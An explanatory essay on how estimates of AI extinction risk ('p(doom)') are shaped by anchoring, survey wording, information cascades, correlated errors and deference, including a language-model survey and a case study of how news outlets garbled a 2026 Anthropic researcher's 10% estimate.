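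In reaching these answers, the sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the extinction of many large mammals on most continents after humans arrived. The concerned group was also more willing to trust a theoretical argument with several steps, whereas the sceptics wanted to see dangerous behaviour in real systems before changing their minds. Each approach has worked well on some questions and badly on others, and nobody has a record of which one works for technologies like this.

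The groups' longer-term forecasts were much closer. Over the next thousand years, the sceptics gave a 30% chance and the concerned group a 40% chance that AI would cause extinction, halve the population or make people's lives very bad. Some sceptics were also more worried than their label suggests. One said governments should respond to a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying in the same way as to a 25% chance, because both were far too high.

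## How one stated number pulls other people's estimates

Most people who hear a p(doom) have no firm view of their own, unlike the concerned and sceptical forecasters in the 2023 study, whose views were already firm and hardly changed over eight weeks of argument. Suppose Lena would have put the risk at 5% last week. After hearing a famous researcher say 30% on a podcast, she now says 15%.

Lena is anchoring on the researcher's number if seeing 30 on a raffle ticket would have moved her estimate just as far. She is deferring to him if she changed her estimate because she thinks he knows more than she does. Her friends might then follow her and one another and keep quiet about their own doubts, which would be an information cascade. If a journalist averages the answers of the researcher, Lena and four of her friends and reports the result as the view of six people, the journalist is double-counting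 the researcher. Anchoring is a mistake, but deference can be sensible, and a cascade can form even when everyone in it reasons well. Double-counting is the fault of whoever combines the answers.

### Anchoring on numbers that mean nothing

*Judgment under Uncertainty* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1974) describes the best-known experiment on anchoring. The researchers spun a wheel of fortune in front of each participant, asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number on the wheel, and then asked for an estimate of the percentage. The median estimate was 25% among people who saw the wheel stop at 10, and 45% among people who saw it stop at 65. Paying people for accuracy didn't shrink the gap.

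You can measure the pull by dividing the gap between the answers by the gap between the anchors, which here gives 20/55, or 36%. The result would be 0% if people ignored the wheel and 100% if they repeated its number. In a 1995 study by Karen Jacowitz and Kahneman, people first considered whether the Mississippi was longer or shorter than either 70 or 2,000 miles. Their median estimates were 300 and 1,500 miles, a pull of 62%. People who saw neither number said 800. The river is about 2,300 miles long, so the high anchor moved estimates closer to the true length.

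Anchoring affects professionals too. In 2006 Birte Englich, Thomas Mussweiler and Fritz Strack gave German legal professionals a shoplifting case and a pair of dice loaded to total either 3 or 9. The participants rolled the dice, considered whether the sentence in months should be higher or lower than the total, and then chose a sentence. Those who rolled 3 gave about 5.3 months on average and those who rolled 9 gave about 7.8, a difference equal to 42% of the gap between the two rolls. The study had only a few dozen participants.

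Estate agents' estimates moved about as far in a 1987 study by Gregory Northcraft and Margaret Neale. The agents visited a house and received an information pack, which listed the asking price as $65,900 for some and $83,900 for others. Their average valuations were about $67,800 and $75,200, a gap 41% as large as the one between the asking prices. Some of that pull may have been reasonable, because an asking price is evidence of what the seller thinks the house is worth. A researcher's p(doom) is more like an asking price than a roll of the dice, so it is similarly hard to say how much of Lena's move was a mistake.

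Anchoring has held up better than many famous findings in psychology. In 2014 the Many Labs project repeated four anchoring questions with 6,344 people in 36 samples, and the effects were larger than in the original study. Studies of whether anchors change how much people will pay had given less consistent results. *Robustness of anchoring effects on preferential judgments* pooled those studies, added new replications and concluded that the effect was generally robust there too. But two careful replications found no effect from numbers flashed too quickly for people to notice.

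Claims about who resists anchors, and when, have weaker support. Most tests of individual susceptibility are too unreliable to show which forecasters are especially prone to anchoring. FORRT's *The Anchoring-and-Adjustment Heuristic*, a page from a project that tracks replications, lists two attempts to repeat findings by Nicholas Epley and Thomas Gilovich. One found evidence against the claim that warnings help people adjust further from anchors they have thought of themselves. The other confirmed anchoring but not the effect of warnings. So when a researcher gives a p(doom) of 30% and adds that nobody should take it too seriously, the caveat may do little to reduce the number's effect on other people's estimates.

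### Numbers on the questionnaire

Few people have a p(doom) in mind before someone asks, so their answer can easily come from the wording of the question. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists anchoring among the known weaknesses of expert surveys. The most extreme example is the public survey in which estimates fell about a millionfold when people answered in odds.

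The first version of that survey went to 912 college graduates, whose median estimate of the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 was 2%, or 1 in 50. In a follow-up, people from the same sample first read ten examples of probabilities, including the lifetime chance of dying from lightning (1 in 300,000) and the chance that a random newborn becomes an American president (1 in 10 million). They then gave their own estimates in the form "1 in X", and the median was 1 in 30 million.

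The follow-up changed both the format and the examples, so it can't show which mattered. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement thought the format was important, because people mostly see odds used for lotteries and percentages for elections. Another suspected the examples, and suggested either repeating them as percentages, so that the lightning figure would become 0.0003%, or keeping the odds but using everyday examples, such as the 1 in 6 chance of rolling a five. If the examples caused the lower estimate, the 1 in 30 million is no more trustworthy than the 2%.

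Grace and colleagues doubt that estimates from people who know the subject would drop so far, since the researchers in their survey who had thought more about AI risk gave higher numbers. This is a weak reason, because someone can worry about a risk for years without knowing whether 2% or 0.02% better describes her belief.

A much smaller change, in how people entered their answers, also affected the results of a poll of Americans in AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*. Some people typed their p(doom) into a box, some moved a slider and others clicked a button for a range. Those who clicked buttons gave substantially lower answers. One of the two people who ran the poll thought this was because the buttons for "less than 1%" and "1–5%" made low answers seem more acceptable.

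### What happens when people hear an expert's number

No published experiment seems to have randomly given people different p(doom)s from a named expert and measured how far their own estimates moved. The AI Impacts poll comes closest. In its main round, 500 people gave a p(doom) before and after reading one of eleven arguments. The argument that experts take the risk seriously was the least effective at raising estimates, although people who warn about AI use it constantly.

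A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* found a likely reason why the argument lowered people's estimates. The argument included 5% as an example of what experts believe, but the people polled had started with an average of 24% and a median of 11%, so someone who started at the average would lower their estimate by moving towards the experts' figure. A later version, in AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*, gives a range of 0.4% to 5%, which might lower estimates further. Campaigners who quote expert surveys to alarm the public may therefore make people less worried.

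That explanation fits, but the poll was too noisy to establish it. Across all eleven arguments, 65% of people didn't change their answer, 20% went up and 15% went down. One was a dummy argument that AI might contribute a lot to music production, and people rated it the third most compelling. In an earlier round with counterarguments listed underneath, 21 people lowered their estimates and only 7 raised them. The same commenter wanted to see the poll repeated with the opinions of Hinton, Bengio, Musk and LeCun, whose estimates are far apart.

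Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed the audience before and after a Harvard event where Soares spoke. Soares is president of MIRI and wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Yudkowsky. After his talk, Kestin raised counterarguments in a conversation with him, and then the audience asked questions. The survey asked for the probability of extinction or permanent disempowerment if AI companies proceed largely unimpeded. Among the 89 people who answered both times, the average rose from 50.5% to 56.9%.

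| Familiarity before the talk | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

Newcomers also gained the most confidence. Before the talk, people's knowledge of the subject didn't predict how worried they were, but an hour later, those who had known less were more worried than those who had known more.

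This is what you would expect if newcomers deferred to Soares, but also if they learned something from his arguments. No comparison group heard a different talk. Some people may also have given the answer they thought the speaker wanted, although the poll was anonymous.

The same problems affect a larger study by a group that tries to raise awareness of these risks. In Existential Risk Observatory's *Paper Summary*, 500 American and Dutch adults each read an article or watched a video about the danger, including videos with Musk and Stephen Hawking. Their average estimate of the probability of extinction from AI within a century rose from 13.5% to 20.3%, and videos had a larger effect than articles. Again, everyone received a warning, so the study can't separate the effects of a famous speaker, an argument, and answering the same question twice.

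Experts seem harder to move. AI professionals hardly changed their opinions in Field's reading experiment, which included a passage by Stuart Russell, who wrote a leading AI textbook. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament was a longer test, and Karger and colleagues found that neither side moved the other much. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) explains that participants saw the other groups' forecasts only after they had forecast alone and talked within their own group. But the organisers had given everyone earlier expert estimates where these existed, so some anchoring may have happened before anyone wrote down a forecast.

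A cheap experiment could separate the effect of anchoring on p(doom) estimates from the effect of trusting an expert. Suppose some people see a lottery machine produce either 5 or 50 before they give their estimate, and others hear that a prominent researcher's p(doom) is 5% or 50%. If the lottery groups average 12% and 17%, anchoring accounts for 5 points. If the other two groups average 10% and 28%, the gap is 18 points, and the additional 13 come from trusting the researcher. Asking everyone again a month later would show whether the effect lasts.

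People can move towards others' numbers without becoming less accurate. *Interval Elicitation of Forecasts in a Prediction Market* (2014) describes an experiment in which half the forecasters had to give a lowest, highest and best estimate before they could trade. Their best estimates showed no sign of anchoring on the market's current forecast. When these forecasters traded, they moved closer to it, and accuracy didn't suffer. But a market forecast combines many people's judgments on questions that soon have answers, so this result may not apply to a p(doom) given on a podcast, which is one person's judgment on a question that may never be answered.

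### Groups of equals and groups with a star

In 2011 Jan Lorenz and colleagues put 144 students in Zurich into groups of twelve and asked them factual questions about Switzerland, such as its population density. Each student answered every question five times and earned money for accuracy. Between rounds, some students saw the group's average, some saw everyone's answers, and some saw neither. Among those who saw the average or the individual answers, estimates moved closer together and confidence rose, but the group's average hardly became more accurate, so their agreement was not a sign that they knew more.

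Joshua Becker, Devon Brackbill and Damon Centola got a more hopeful result in 2017. They had 1,360 people, in groups of 40, estimate things like the number of sweets in a jar. In some groups, every person saw the average answer of four others, and nobody was more visible than anyone else. The average answer in these groups became more accurate as people revised their estimates, because those who had started closer to the truth tended to change theirs less.

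In other groups, everyone saw the same central person's answer. The group's average moved towards that answer. The average became more accurate if the central person's answer was on the same side of it as the true answer, and less accurate if not.

A group's average estimate can depend heavily on whose guess the others see, even when the group's knowledge stays the same. Suppose a jar holds 100 sweets and four people guess 100, 120, 140 and 200, for an average of 140. If the first three see only the guess of 200 and each moves halfway towards it, the average rises to 170. If the last three instead see only the guess of 100 and each moves halfway towards it, the average falls to 120.

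Most people see a few famous p(doom) estimates and very few see what an ordinary engineer thinks, so the public debate looks more like the groups with a central person. It may also lack what helped the groups of equals, which was that better-informed people were more stubborn. People who know how to estimate sweets in a jar have reason to stick to their answers, but nobody knows whether the people most stubborn about p(doom) are the best informed.

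Forecasters can reduce the influence of famous names with the Delphi method, in which experts revise their answers after seeing anonymous feedback from the others. But people can still anchor on a number without knowing who gave it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* cites a review of 13 Delphi studies on the future of AI from 2014 to 2024.

### How a cascade forms

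In 1992 Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch showed that a crowd can reach the wrong answer even if everyone in it reasons correctly. For example, people might say in turn whether AGI will arrive by 2035. Each has private evidence that points to the right answer 70% of the time, and hears the earlier answers but not the reasons for them.

The first person answers according to her own evidence. If the second person's evidence supports her answer, he gives the same answer. If it supports the other answer, he has equally strong evidence for both and tosses a coin. The table shows the possible outcomes.

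| Private evidence | Both give the right answer | Both give the wrong answer | They disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right for both | 49% | 0% | 0% |
| Right for the first only | 10.5% | 0% | 10.5% |
| Right for the second only | 0% | 10.5% | 10.5% |
| Wrong for both | 0% | 9% | 0% |
| Total | 59.5% | 19.5% | 21% |

Suppose the first two people both say yes, but the third person's evidence points to no. The first yes favours AGI by 2035 by 7 to 3. The second favours it by only 0.85 to 0.65, because it may have come from a coin toss. Together they favour it by about 3.05 to 1. The third person's evidence counts against it by 7 to 3, which leaves odds of about 1.3 to 1 in favour, so she also says yes, with only 57% confidence. She would have said yes whatever her evidence was, so the fourth person learns nothing from her answer and is in the same position as she was. Everyone after that also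 says yes.

If the first two people disagree, their answers cancel out and the third person is in the same position as the first. The chance that no cascade has begun is 21% after two people, about 4% after four and about 0.04% after ten. The crowd ends up right about 75% of the time, however many people join. Three people who compared their private evidence and took a majority vote would be right 78% of the time, and 25 people would be right about 98% of the time.

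A cascade is also fragile. A thousand people saying yes are still only as informative as the first two, so a newcomer whose own evidence is right 80% of the time should ignore them all. If she also explained her evidence, the people after her might change their answers. But if she mistook the cascade for a thousand independent opinions, she would give up her own.

Cascades do occur in laboratories. In 1997 Lisa Anderson and Charles Holt had students guess in turn which of two urns the experimenters were using, after each student had privately seen one ball drawn from that urn. Cascades formed in 41 of the 56 rounds in which the earlier choices made one possible. But Georg Weizsäcker's 2010 analysis of 13 such experiments found that people typically go against their own evidence only when the odds that this is the right choice are better than about 2 to 1. The third person in the example had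 odds of only 1.3 to 1, so a typical person in her place would have followed their own evidence. Real cascades therefore probably start later than the model suggests, after more people have revealed what they know.

The model also assumes that people answer only yes or no. If everyone stated an exact probability, the second person would say 84% when his evidence agreed with the first person's yes and 50% when it didn't, so the third person would know what he had seen. After hearing 84%, she would say 70% if her own evidence pointed to no and 93% if it pointed to yes, so the fourth person would know what she had seen. In this respect, publishing numbers protects people from cascades. The protection weakens if people round their p(doom) to 10% or 20%, and it disappears when others see only a decision, such as whether someone signed an open letter or left a doctorate to work on AI safety.

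### Why twenty opinions can be worth two

Even if nobody copies anyone else, a person combining several estimates has to know how much of the evidence behind them is shared. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) uses an example from Tetlock in which a president's advisers each give a plan a 70% chance of success. If there are four advisers who each started at 50% and have separate evidence, the combined odds are (7/3)⁴, or about 30 to 1, and the president should conclude that the chance is 97%. If they all relied on the same memo, the chance is still 70%.

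Tetlock found in a large forecasting tournament that pushing a group's combined estimate further from 50% made it more accurate. If diverse forecasters thought something was 30% likely, a good adjustment might lower that to 15% or 10%. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* suggests that readers might similarly lower a 20% chance of transformative AGI to 10% or 7% after reading several sceptical essays. This is only right if the essays contain different information, because if they all make the same argument, the adjustment counts it several times.

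A standard formula gives the number of independent people that a group with correlated errors is worth. Suppose n people's errors each have variance s², and any two people's errors have correlation r. The variance of their average estimate is then s²(1 + (n − 1)r)/n. The average of m independent estimates would have variance s²/m, so the group is worth n/(1 + (n − 1)r) independent people.

| Correlation between errors | 5 people | 20 people | 100 people |
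|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 20 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 3.6 | 6.9 | 9.2 |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

A correlation of 0.5 means that half the variance in each person's error comes from something everyone shares, such as a report they have all read. Averaging twenty such people's estimates is then only as accurate as averaging 20/10.5, or about 1.9, independent estimates, and adding more people can't raise that number above two. Even at a correlation of 0.1, a hundred people's estimates are equivalent to only about nine independent ones.

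Ignoring the overlap can make you far too confident. Suppose you start with a p(doom) of 5% and multiply the odds by 1.3 for each worried expert you meet. Twenty independent experts would raise your estimate to 91%, but if their errors are correlated at 0.5, it should rise only to about 8%. Someone who kept meeting unworried experts and made the same mistake would end up with an estimate that was far too low.

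### Whom AI forecasters defer to

Nobody has measured the correlation for AGI dates, but one survey gives some idea of where it might come from. In October 2022, Sam Clarke asked users of the Effective Altruism Forum and LessWrong to name, in order, the three people they deferred to most on AGI dates. *Deference on AI timelines* reports the answers of 91 respondents.

Respondents most often named their own independent impression and Ajeya Cotra, each at least twice as often as any of the remaining answers. Next were Kokotajlo, Christiano, Yudkowsky and Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, followed by many people with fewer mentions. Giving three points for a first choice, two for a second and one for a third changed the order only slightly.

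The organisers put Cotra, Karnofsky, Christiano and Cotra's report into a single cluster because their views rested on similar assumptions and arguments. Someone who named Cotra, Karnofsky and Christiano as her three choices was therefore getting little more than one independent view, though she might have thought she was getting three.

The survey's sample was weak because anyone who saw the forum post could reply. The organisers said the respondents probably didn't represent forum users, let alone everyone who makes decisions based on AGI dates. They didn't ask how much weight people gave to each name, or specify how much work someone had to do before her view counted as her own. A commenter thought people might be reluctant to admit, even to themselves, that they had no view of their own, and suggested retitling the results "Who do people claim to defer to?"

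One respondent later said they had probably claimed an independent view in the survey, though they couldn't remember for certain. Looking back, they thought they had mostly been confused, disagreed with other people's methods and picked up beliefs from those around them. They said that Cotra's dates of 2040 or 2050 and Kokotajlo's of five to seven years had largely shaped even the views they considered their own, although they wouldn't have given those forecasts so much weight on first reading them. This is only one person's recollection, but it suggests that the survey undercounted deference.

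The people at the top of the list defer as well. Cotra has since written that she defers heavily on AGI dates to engineers at METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, because they have much more hands-on experience with the most advanced systems. That seems a good reason, but anyone who now averages her date with theirs is counting the engineers twice. Cotra's readers can avoid this only because she disclosed whom she defers to.

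### What language models say

Language models may be the largest group of forecasters whose opinions overlap. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 models from 33 developers for the probability that AI causes human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. He used the exact wording of a question from Grace and colleagues' 2023 survey to compare the models with the 1,321 researchers who had answered it. He asked each model five times and gave it no web access.

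| | AI researchers, 2023 | Language models, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 5% | 10% |
| Mean | 16.2% | 10.2% |
| Middle 90% of answers | 0% to 70% | 3.5% to 15.8% |
| Standard deviation, in points | 23.0 | 4.6 |

The models agree so closely partly because Kauk averaged each model's five answers, which removes some random variation. His consistency figures suggest that the standard deviation would be about 6 points without the averaging, still only a quarter of that among the researchers.

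Agreement alone doesn't show that the models' answers were copied, since accurate independent estimates would also agree. But 18% of the models' explanations mentioned surveys, experts, forecasters or similar sources, and such sources may have influenced others that didn't mention them. Kauk concludes that the answers are unlikely to be independent judgments. He thinks they plausibly reflect an average of what people have written, which developers then shaped when they trained the models to behave well. The answers don't simply repeat the 2023 survey's result for this question, since 10% is neither its median nor its mean.

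Some of the variation between models is harder to explain as repetition. For a typical model, the estimate rose from 7.0% at the lowest prices to 13.2% at the highest, and expensive models tend to be more capable. Newer models' estimates were closer together than older models' estimates, but not higher. More reasoning barely changed the estimates but raised the upper end of the ranges the models gave. Kauk says this would fit with models beginning to understand their own abilities, but that it doesn't prove it. Newer models' estimates may be closer together because the models share more training data, including published estimates of p(doom).

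If the models' errors are correlated at 0.5, all 241 together provide about as much information as two independent forecasters, and the four on the Forecasting Research Institute's dashboard provide as much as 1.6. Someone who asks three chatbots and gets about 10% from each could easily think she has found a consensus, though Kauk warns that none exists among people. If she repeats the figure online, it may end up in the training data of the next models.

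Kauk used a single English prompt, and the question may already have been in the models' training data. He suggests varying the question's wording and language, and testing whether models trained without published estimates still give similar ones. If such a model still gave 10%, it would be much harder to dismiss the figure as a repetition of published estimates.

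## How much trust a prominent person's number deserves

When someone gives a p(doom), you can look up their exact words, their record and what they stand to gain. Evan Hubinger's September 2026 estimate is a good one to check because a great many people heard about it, many of them in a garbled form.

On 8 September the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text. He explained on X that neither company was acting responsibly, and that the people building AI earnestly believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". That night Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and added, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*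 (Maxwell, 2026) reproduces both posts. *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (Axios, 2026) adds a post by Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic safety team.

| Speaker | Event | Deadline | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coxon, on what AI developers believe | AI "could kill us all" | The end of the decade | None |
| Hubinger, on his own view | AI kills all humans | Within ten years, so September 2036 | More than 10% |
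| Marks, on what AI developers believe | Extinction "or similarly bad outcomes" | Could be "the next few years" | None |

Coxon reported a belief that something could happen, which is compatible with a probability of either 1% or 50%. Only Hubinger gave a number. He also wrote that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and wasn't clearly on track to have one. According to NDTV, he added that he thought the risk from present models was low and that he worried about superintelligence arising from self-improving AI systems.

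### How the number changed in the retelling

Coxon's deadline, "by the end of the decade", sounds like Hubinger's, "within the next decade", but they are about six years apart. The headline of Chen (2026), *10% Chance AI Kills Us by 2030, Warns Jacob Coxon*, combines Hubinger's number with Coxon's deadline and credits Coxon with both, although the article reports Hubinger's estimate correctly. Leong (2026), in *Anthropic Safety Researcher Quits, Warns AI Could Kill All Humans By 2036*, gave Coxon Hubinger's deadline. Leong also called Coxon a safety researcher, which makes him sound like more of an authority on the danger than his job made him. Shendruk's essay about why nobody should trust such numbers quotes Hubinger correctly, but a few paragraphs later it moves his deadline to 2030.

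An estimate of extinction risk depends heavily on its deadline. If the risk were the same every year, a 10% chance of extinction within ten years would mean about a 4.4% chance by the end of 2030. Under the same assumption, someone who thought the chance was 10% by the end of 2030 would give about 22% for the ten years.

Other retellings changed who believed what. The headline of Forlini (2026), *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, presents Coxon's report of other people's belief as his own claim. Hopkins (2026), in *An Anthropic Researcher Quit Over AI Extinction Risk*, describes Hubinger as Coxon's "boss", though the two worked on different things. Maxwell opens by saying the danger exists "without proper safeguards", a condition Hubinger hadn't stated. PBS softened Coxon's post to a warning that some people in the field think AI could threaten human life.

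Cantrill (2026) made a subtler mistake in *The contagion of fear* by writing that Coxon had claimed a probability above 10% and that Hubinger had then agreed. A reader would think two researchers had arrived at the same number, but it came from only one person.

Some outlets were careful. Fortune (2026) quoted Hubinger accurately, and Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, explained that Coxon thought the companies' safety work was inadequate for the pressure they are under but hadn't called it fake. Coxon also thought private companies shouldn't decide on their own whether to build such systems. The worst errors were mostly in headlines, which are all that many people read.

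### Reactions

People disagreed about how to read Hubinger's post. Anthropic was weeks away from an IPO that could value it at $2 trillion, and Axios found that many people saw the post as either a terrible blunder or deliberate fear marketing. The writer Cal Newport called it a threat in his title, *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*. Axios suggested that people inside an AI company can use "10%" as shorthand for enormous uncertainty, while ordinary people take it as they would a warning from Boeing's head of safety that the next generation of aircraft had a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe.

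President Trump wasn't worried, but the heads of the AI companies were more receptive. According to Ronacher's *P(doom)* (2026), Amodei published an essay calling for the most advanced AI development to be paced, and Altman and Musk said they agreed. Altman had said he didn't know how anyone could arrive at an estimate of 10%, so he and Amodei could both support a slowdown without agreeing on the number.

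Bryan Cantrill, an engineer who builds computers, thought Coxon and Hubinger had behaved irresponsibly. He confessed that in his first year at university, he and some friends went into a crowded computer lab and announced that a virus was spreading. Students pulled out disks and cut the power, and some lost work in the week before finals. When the pranksters admitted the truth, some people didn't believe them. Cantrill argued that because the public has to trust experts on technical subjects, experts should be most careful when they raise an alarm. He noted that Coxon is not an expert on infrastructure attacks or extinction-level bioweapons, and had mentioned both without elaborating. He also worried that as fear spreads among experts, the number of frightened experts starts to look like evidence.

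That last worry is fair, because a cascade can begin that way. But the prank is a poor comparison, because Cantrill knew there was no virus, while Hubinger apparently believes what he wrote. If experts who see a one-in-ten chance of disaster have to keep quiet until they can prove it, the public will hear about some real dangers too late. Still, Cantrill can reasonably ask for the reasoning behind the number, and Hubinger's short post contained very little.

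Forlini had a similar complaint about Coxon, who named no project to stop and no law to pass. One journalist she quoted pointed out that he hadn't revealed any non-public information about either company. She still thought his post was valuable, partly because it might help other researchers speak up.

### What the polls can't show

In October 2025, before Hubinger's post, 53% of 1,770 American adults told YouGov that AI was at least somewhat likely to destroy humanity, according to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026). The week after the post, Anadolu Ajansı's *Anket* reported a Politico poll in which about a third of respondents called the risk moderate, 20% called it seriously high and 17% thought it almost certain that AI would destroy humanity. Those answers total about 70%, but nobody can tell how much of the increase from 53% is real, because someone might call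 the risk "moderate" without thinking the event "somewhat likely".

The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) understated even this poll's results, reporting that about two-thirds of respondents warned of "moderate risk" when more than half of those people had chosen a stronger answer.

At the end of September, 73% of Americans were concerned about a potential threat to human survival, according to Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which used a third wording of the question. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* allows a better comparison because it tracks the same concern over time. Between 2023 and 2026, the share who were concerned rose from 42% to 61% among liberals but barely changed among conservatives, going from 45% to 44%. Both groups had three years of warnings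 from famous researchers, but only liberals became more worried. This suggests that people's politics affect whose warnings they accept, but it doesn't show whether Hubinger's number had any effect.

### Hinton's two numbers

People quote Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20% chance of AI catastrophe perhaps more than any other, partly because he won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks. He repeated the figure on CNN in August 2026, but in the same interview he said that anyone who estimates such probabilities is "just making a wild guess", as Scribner reports. Lists of p(doom) figures usually give his number without that remark.

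Some lists give a different number for Hinton, such as Newell Street's *On AI Doom*, which puts his personal estimate at 50%. This isn't necessarily an error, because Hinton said in 2024 that he actually thought the risk was above 50%, but that 10 to 20% was more plausible once he took into account the opinions of people he knew who were less worried. The higher number is his independent impression, which is the one to use in an average, and the lower one is his all-things-considered view.

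The time frame of his estimates has varied too. On BBC radio in December 2024, he put the chance of extinction within thirty years at 10 to 20%. After Hubinger's post, he told the BBC that a 10% chance within a decade was "not unreasonable", according to Constantin. At a steady rate, 10% in the first decade would become 27% over thirty years, which is above his earlier range. He may think most of the danger is in the next ten years, or he may have become more worried. He may also have meant only that Hubinger's number wasn't silly, which he could say even if his own estimate were lower.

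Hinton's estimate deserves attention even though he calls it a guess. He could have guessed 0.1%, and his choice of 10 to 20% shows that he takes the danger very seriously. But if he doesn't claim to have a method, other people shouldn't cite the figure as though he had one.

*Fool's Expertise* (2026), Cantrill's second essay on the subject, criticises a prediction Hinton made in 2016. Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would do better than them within five years, or perhaps ten. Cantrill overstates this as a prediction that radiology would cease to exist by 2021, but it was still badly wrong as career advice. In 2025 Hinton told The New York Times that he had been speaking only about analysing images and had got the timing wrong.

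Cantrill thinks Hinton went wrong about radiologists because he knew about image recognition but hadn't asked what they do all day, which includes much more than reading scans. A forecast of extinction is open to the same mistake on a larger scale, since it depends on biology, infrastructure and government as well as AI. American transport investigators send specialists from many fields to an accident because an expert on one cause may know nothing about the others.

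### What insiders know that others don't

There are good reasons to give people like Hubinger more weight than a random commentator. They work with models that nobody outside the company has seen, and they have spent years on questions that most people first heard about in the news. Most people also can't judge the technical arguments themselves, so if they refuse to defer to anybody, they will be relying on a worse-informed guess. Axios, which had been interviewing people inside the companies for months, thought it would be "reckless" not to take them seriously, though it also called their warnings impossible to validate.

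How much to trust Hubinger depends on the claim. When he said AI was speeding up AI research faster than Anthropic had expected, he was describing something only insiders could see. Two months later, METR's rough estimate from the company's internal data was consistent with his claim. He is also one of the best-placed people to know whether Anthropic has a plan for aligning superintelligence, and he had little to gain by admitting that it doesn't.

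His estimate that AI has a better than 10% chance of killing everyone also depends on whether governments would step in, whether other companies would do any better, and how an AI system could kill people in every remote part of the world. Leading an alignment team gives him no special knowledge of these things. Cantrill recommends a RAND report on the last question. Its researchers consulted eleven colleagues, including six experts on biotechnology and two on nuclear weapons, and deliberately avoided AI experts. They concluded extinction would be extremely hard to bring about but couldn't rule it out.

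Cantrill thinks the RAND report deserves considerably more weight than the companies' forecasts. But the RAND researchers left out AI experts to avoid predicting what AI will be able to do. They asked what an AI system would need in order to cause extinction. Hubinger knows more than they do about how soon a system might have it, and estimating the probability of extinction requires both kinds of knowledge.

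Gold objects that Hubinger graduated in 2019 and that he and Coxon each have less than ten years of professional experience. This objection is less serious than it would be in an older field, because companies have been building large language models for less than ten years and nobody's experience with them can go back much further. It is stronger against Hubinger's judgments about how governments and infrastructure fail, because other people have decades of experience with those.

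If you partly defer to other forecasters, an alarming number can change your estimate proportionally far more than a reassuring one given the same weight. If you think the risk is 0.1% and give Hubinger, taking his figure as 10%, a one-in-five chance of having judged it better than you, your estimate should become 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 0.1%, or about 2.1%, roughly twenty times what it was. If you start at 10% and give the same chance to a sceptic who says 0.1%, your estimate only falls to about 8%. This is a correct way to average, but it means that the weight you give an alarming forecaster matters a great deal, so it should depend on what the person knows and not on how frightening the number is.

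### How people become insiders

Insiders aren't a random sample of the people who could have become insiders. Suppose 1,000 young researchers have read the same evidence. A hundred of them put the risk at 30% and the rest at 1%, for an average of 3.9%. Half of the worried group and 2% of the others take jobs in AI safety. The field now has 50 people who say 30% and 18 who say 1%, and their average is about 22%. A journalist who surveys the field will get an average more than five times that of the original 1,000, even though everyone is honest and nobody has learned anything new.

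Narayanan and Kapoor suspected that something similar happens in AI research as a whole, so the staff of AI companies probably tend to expect AI to have enormous effects, whether wonderful or terrible. Marks wrote that more senior employees tend to be more concerned. This may be because they see more, but people also become senior by joining early and staying, and the people who did that believed most strongly in the technology's power to begin with.

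Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, says early believers have been right "again and again" about what AI would be able to do, and better at forecasting it than he was. He doesn't think this makes them right about what comes next. They expect AI that works on AI research to produce runaway progress, while he expects it to run into bottlenecks. He also describes a "religious energy" at the leading companies, which he thinks would distort anyone's view. He shares this impression with friends outside OpenAI and Anthropic, and people inside might describe the outsiders just as unkindly.

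People on every side of this argument have interests, not just AI companies, so pointing out an interest rarely settles which way an estimate is biased. Jensen Huang, who played down the danger in the interview that prompted Cantrill's second essay, runs Nvidia, which sells the chips AI runs on. Lambert supports open models and fears that governments will restrict them.

It's more useful to ask what someone gave up to make a statement. Coxon left two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), so he no longer gains if the company's value goes up. That is good evidence that he means what he says, but not that he is right, since plenty of people have given up more for beliefs that turned out to be false.

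### Fame and track records

An expert's track record is a better reason to trust their forecasts than their fame. For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Tetlock collected tens of thousands of forecasts from 284 experts, mostly on politics and economics. Years of experience and access to classified information made little difference to how well they did. Tetlock also measured each expert's fame by counting the Google results for their name, and found that better-known experts were less well calibrated than obscure ones. He thought this was because journalists like a confident expert with one big idea, while the better forecasters tended to hedge and to draw on many ideas.

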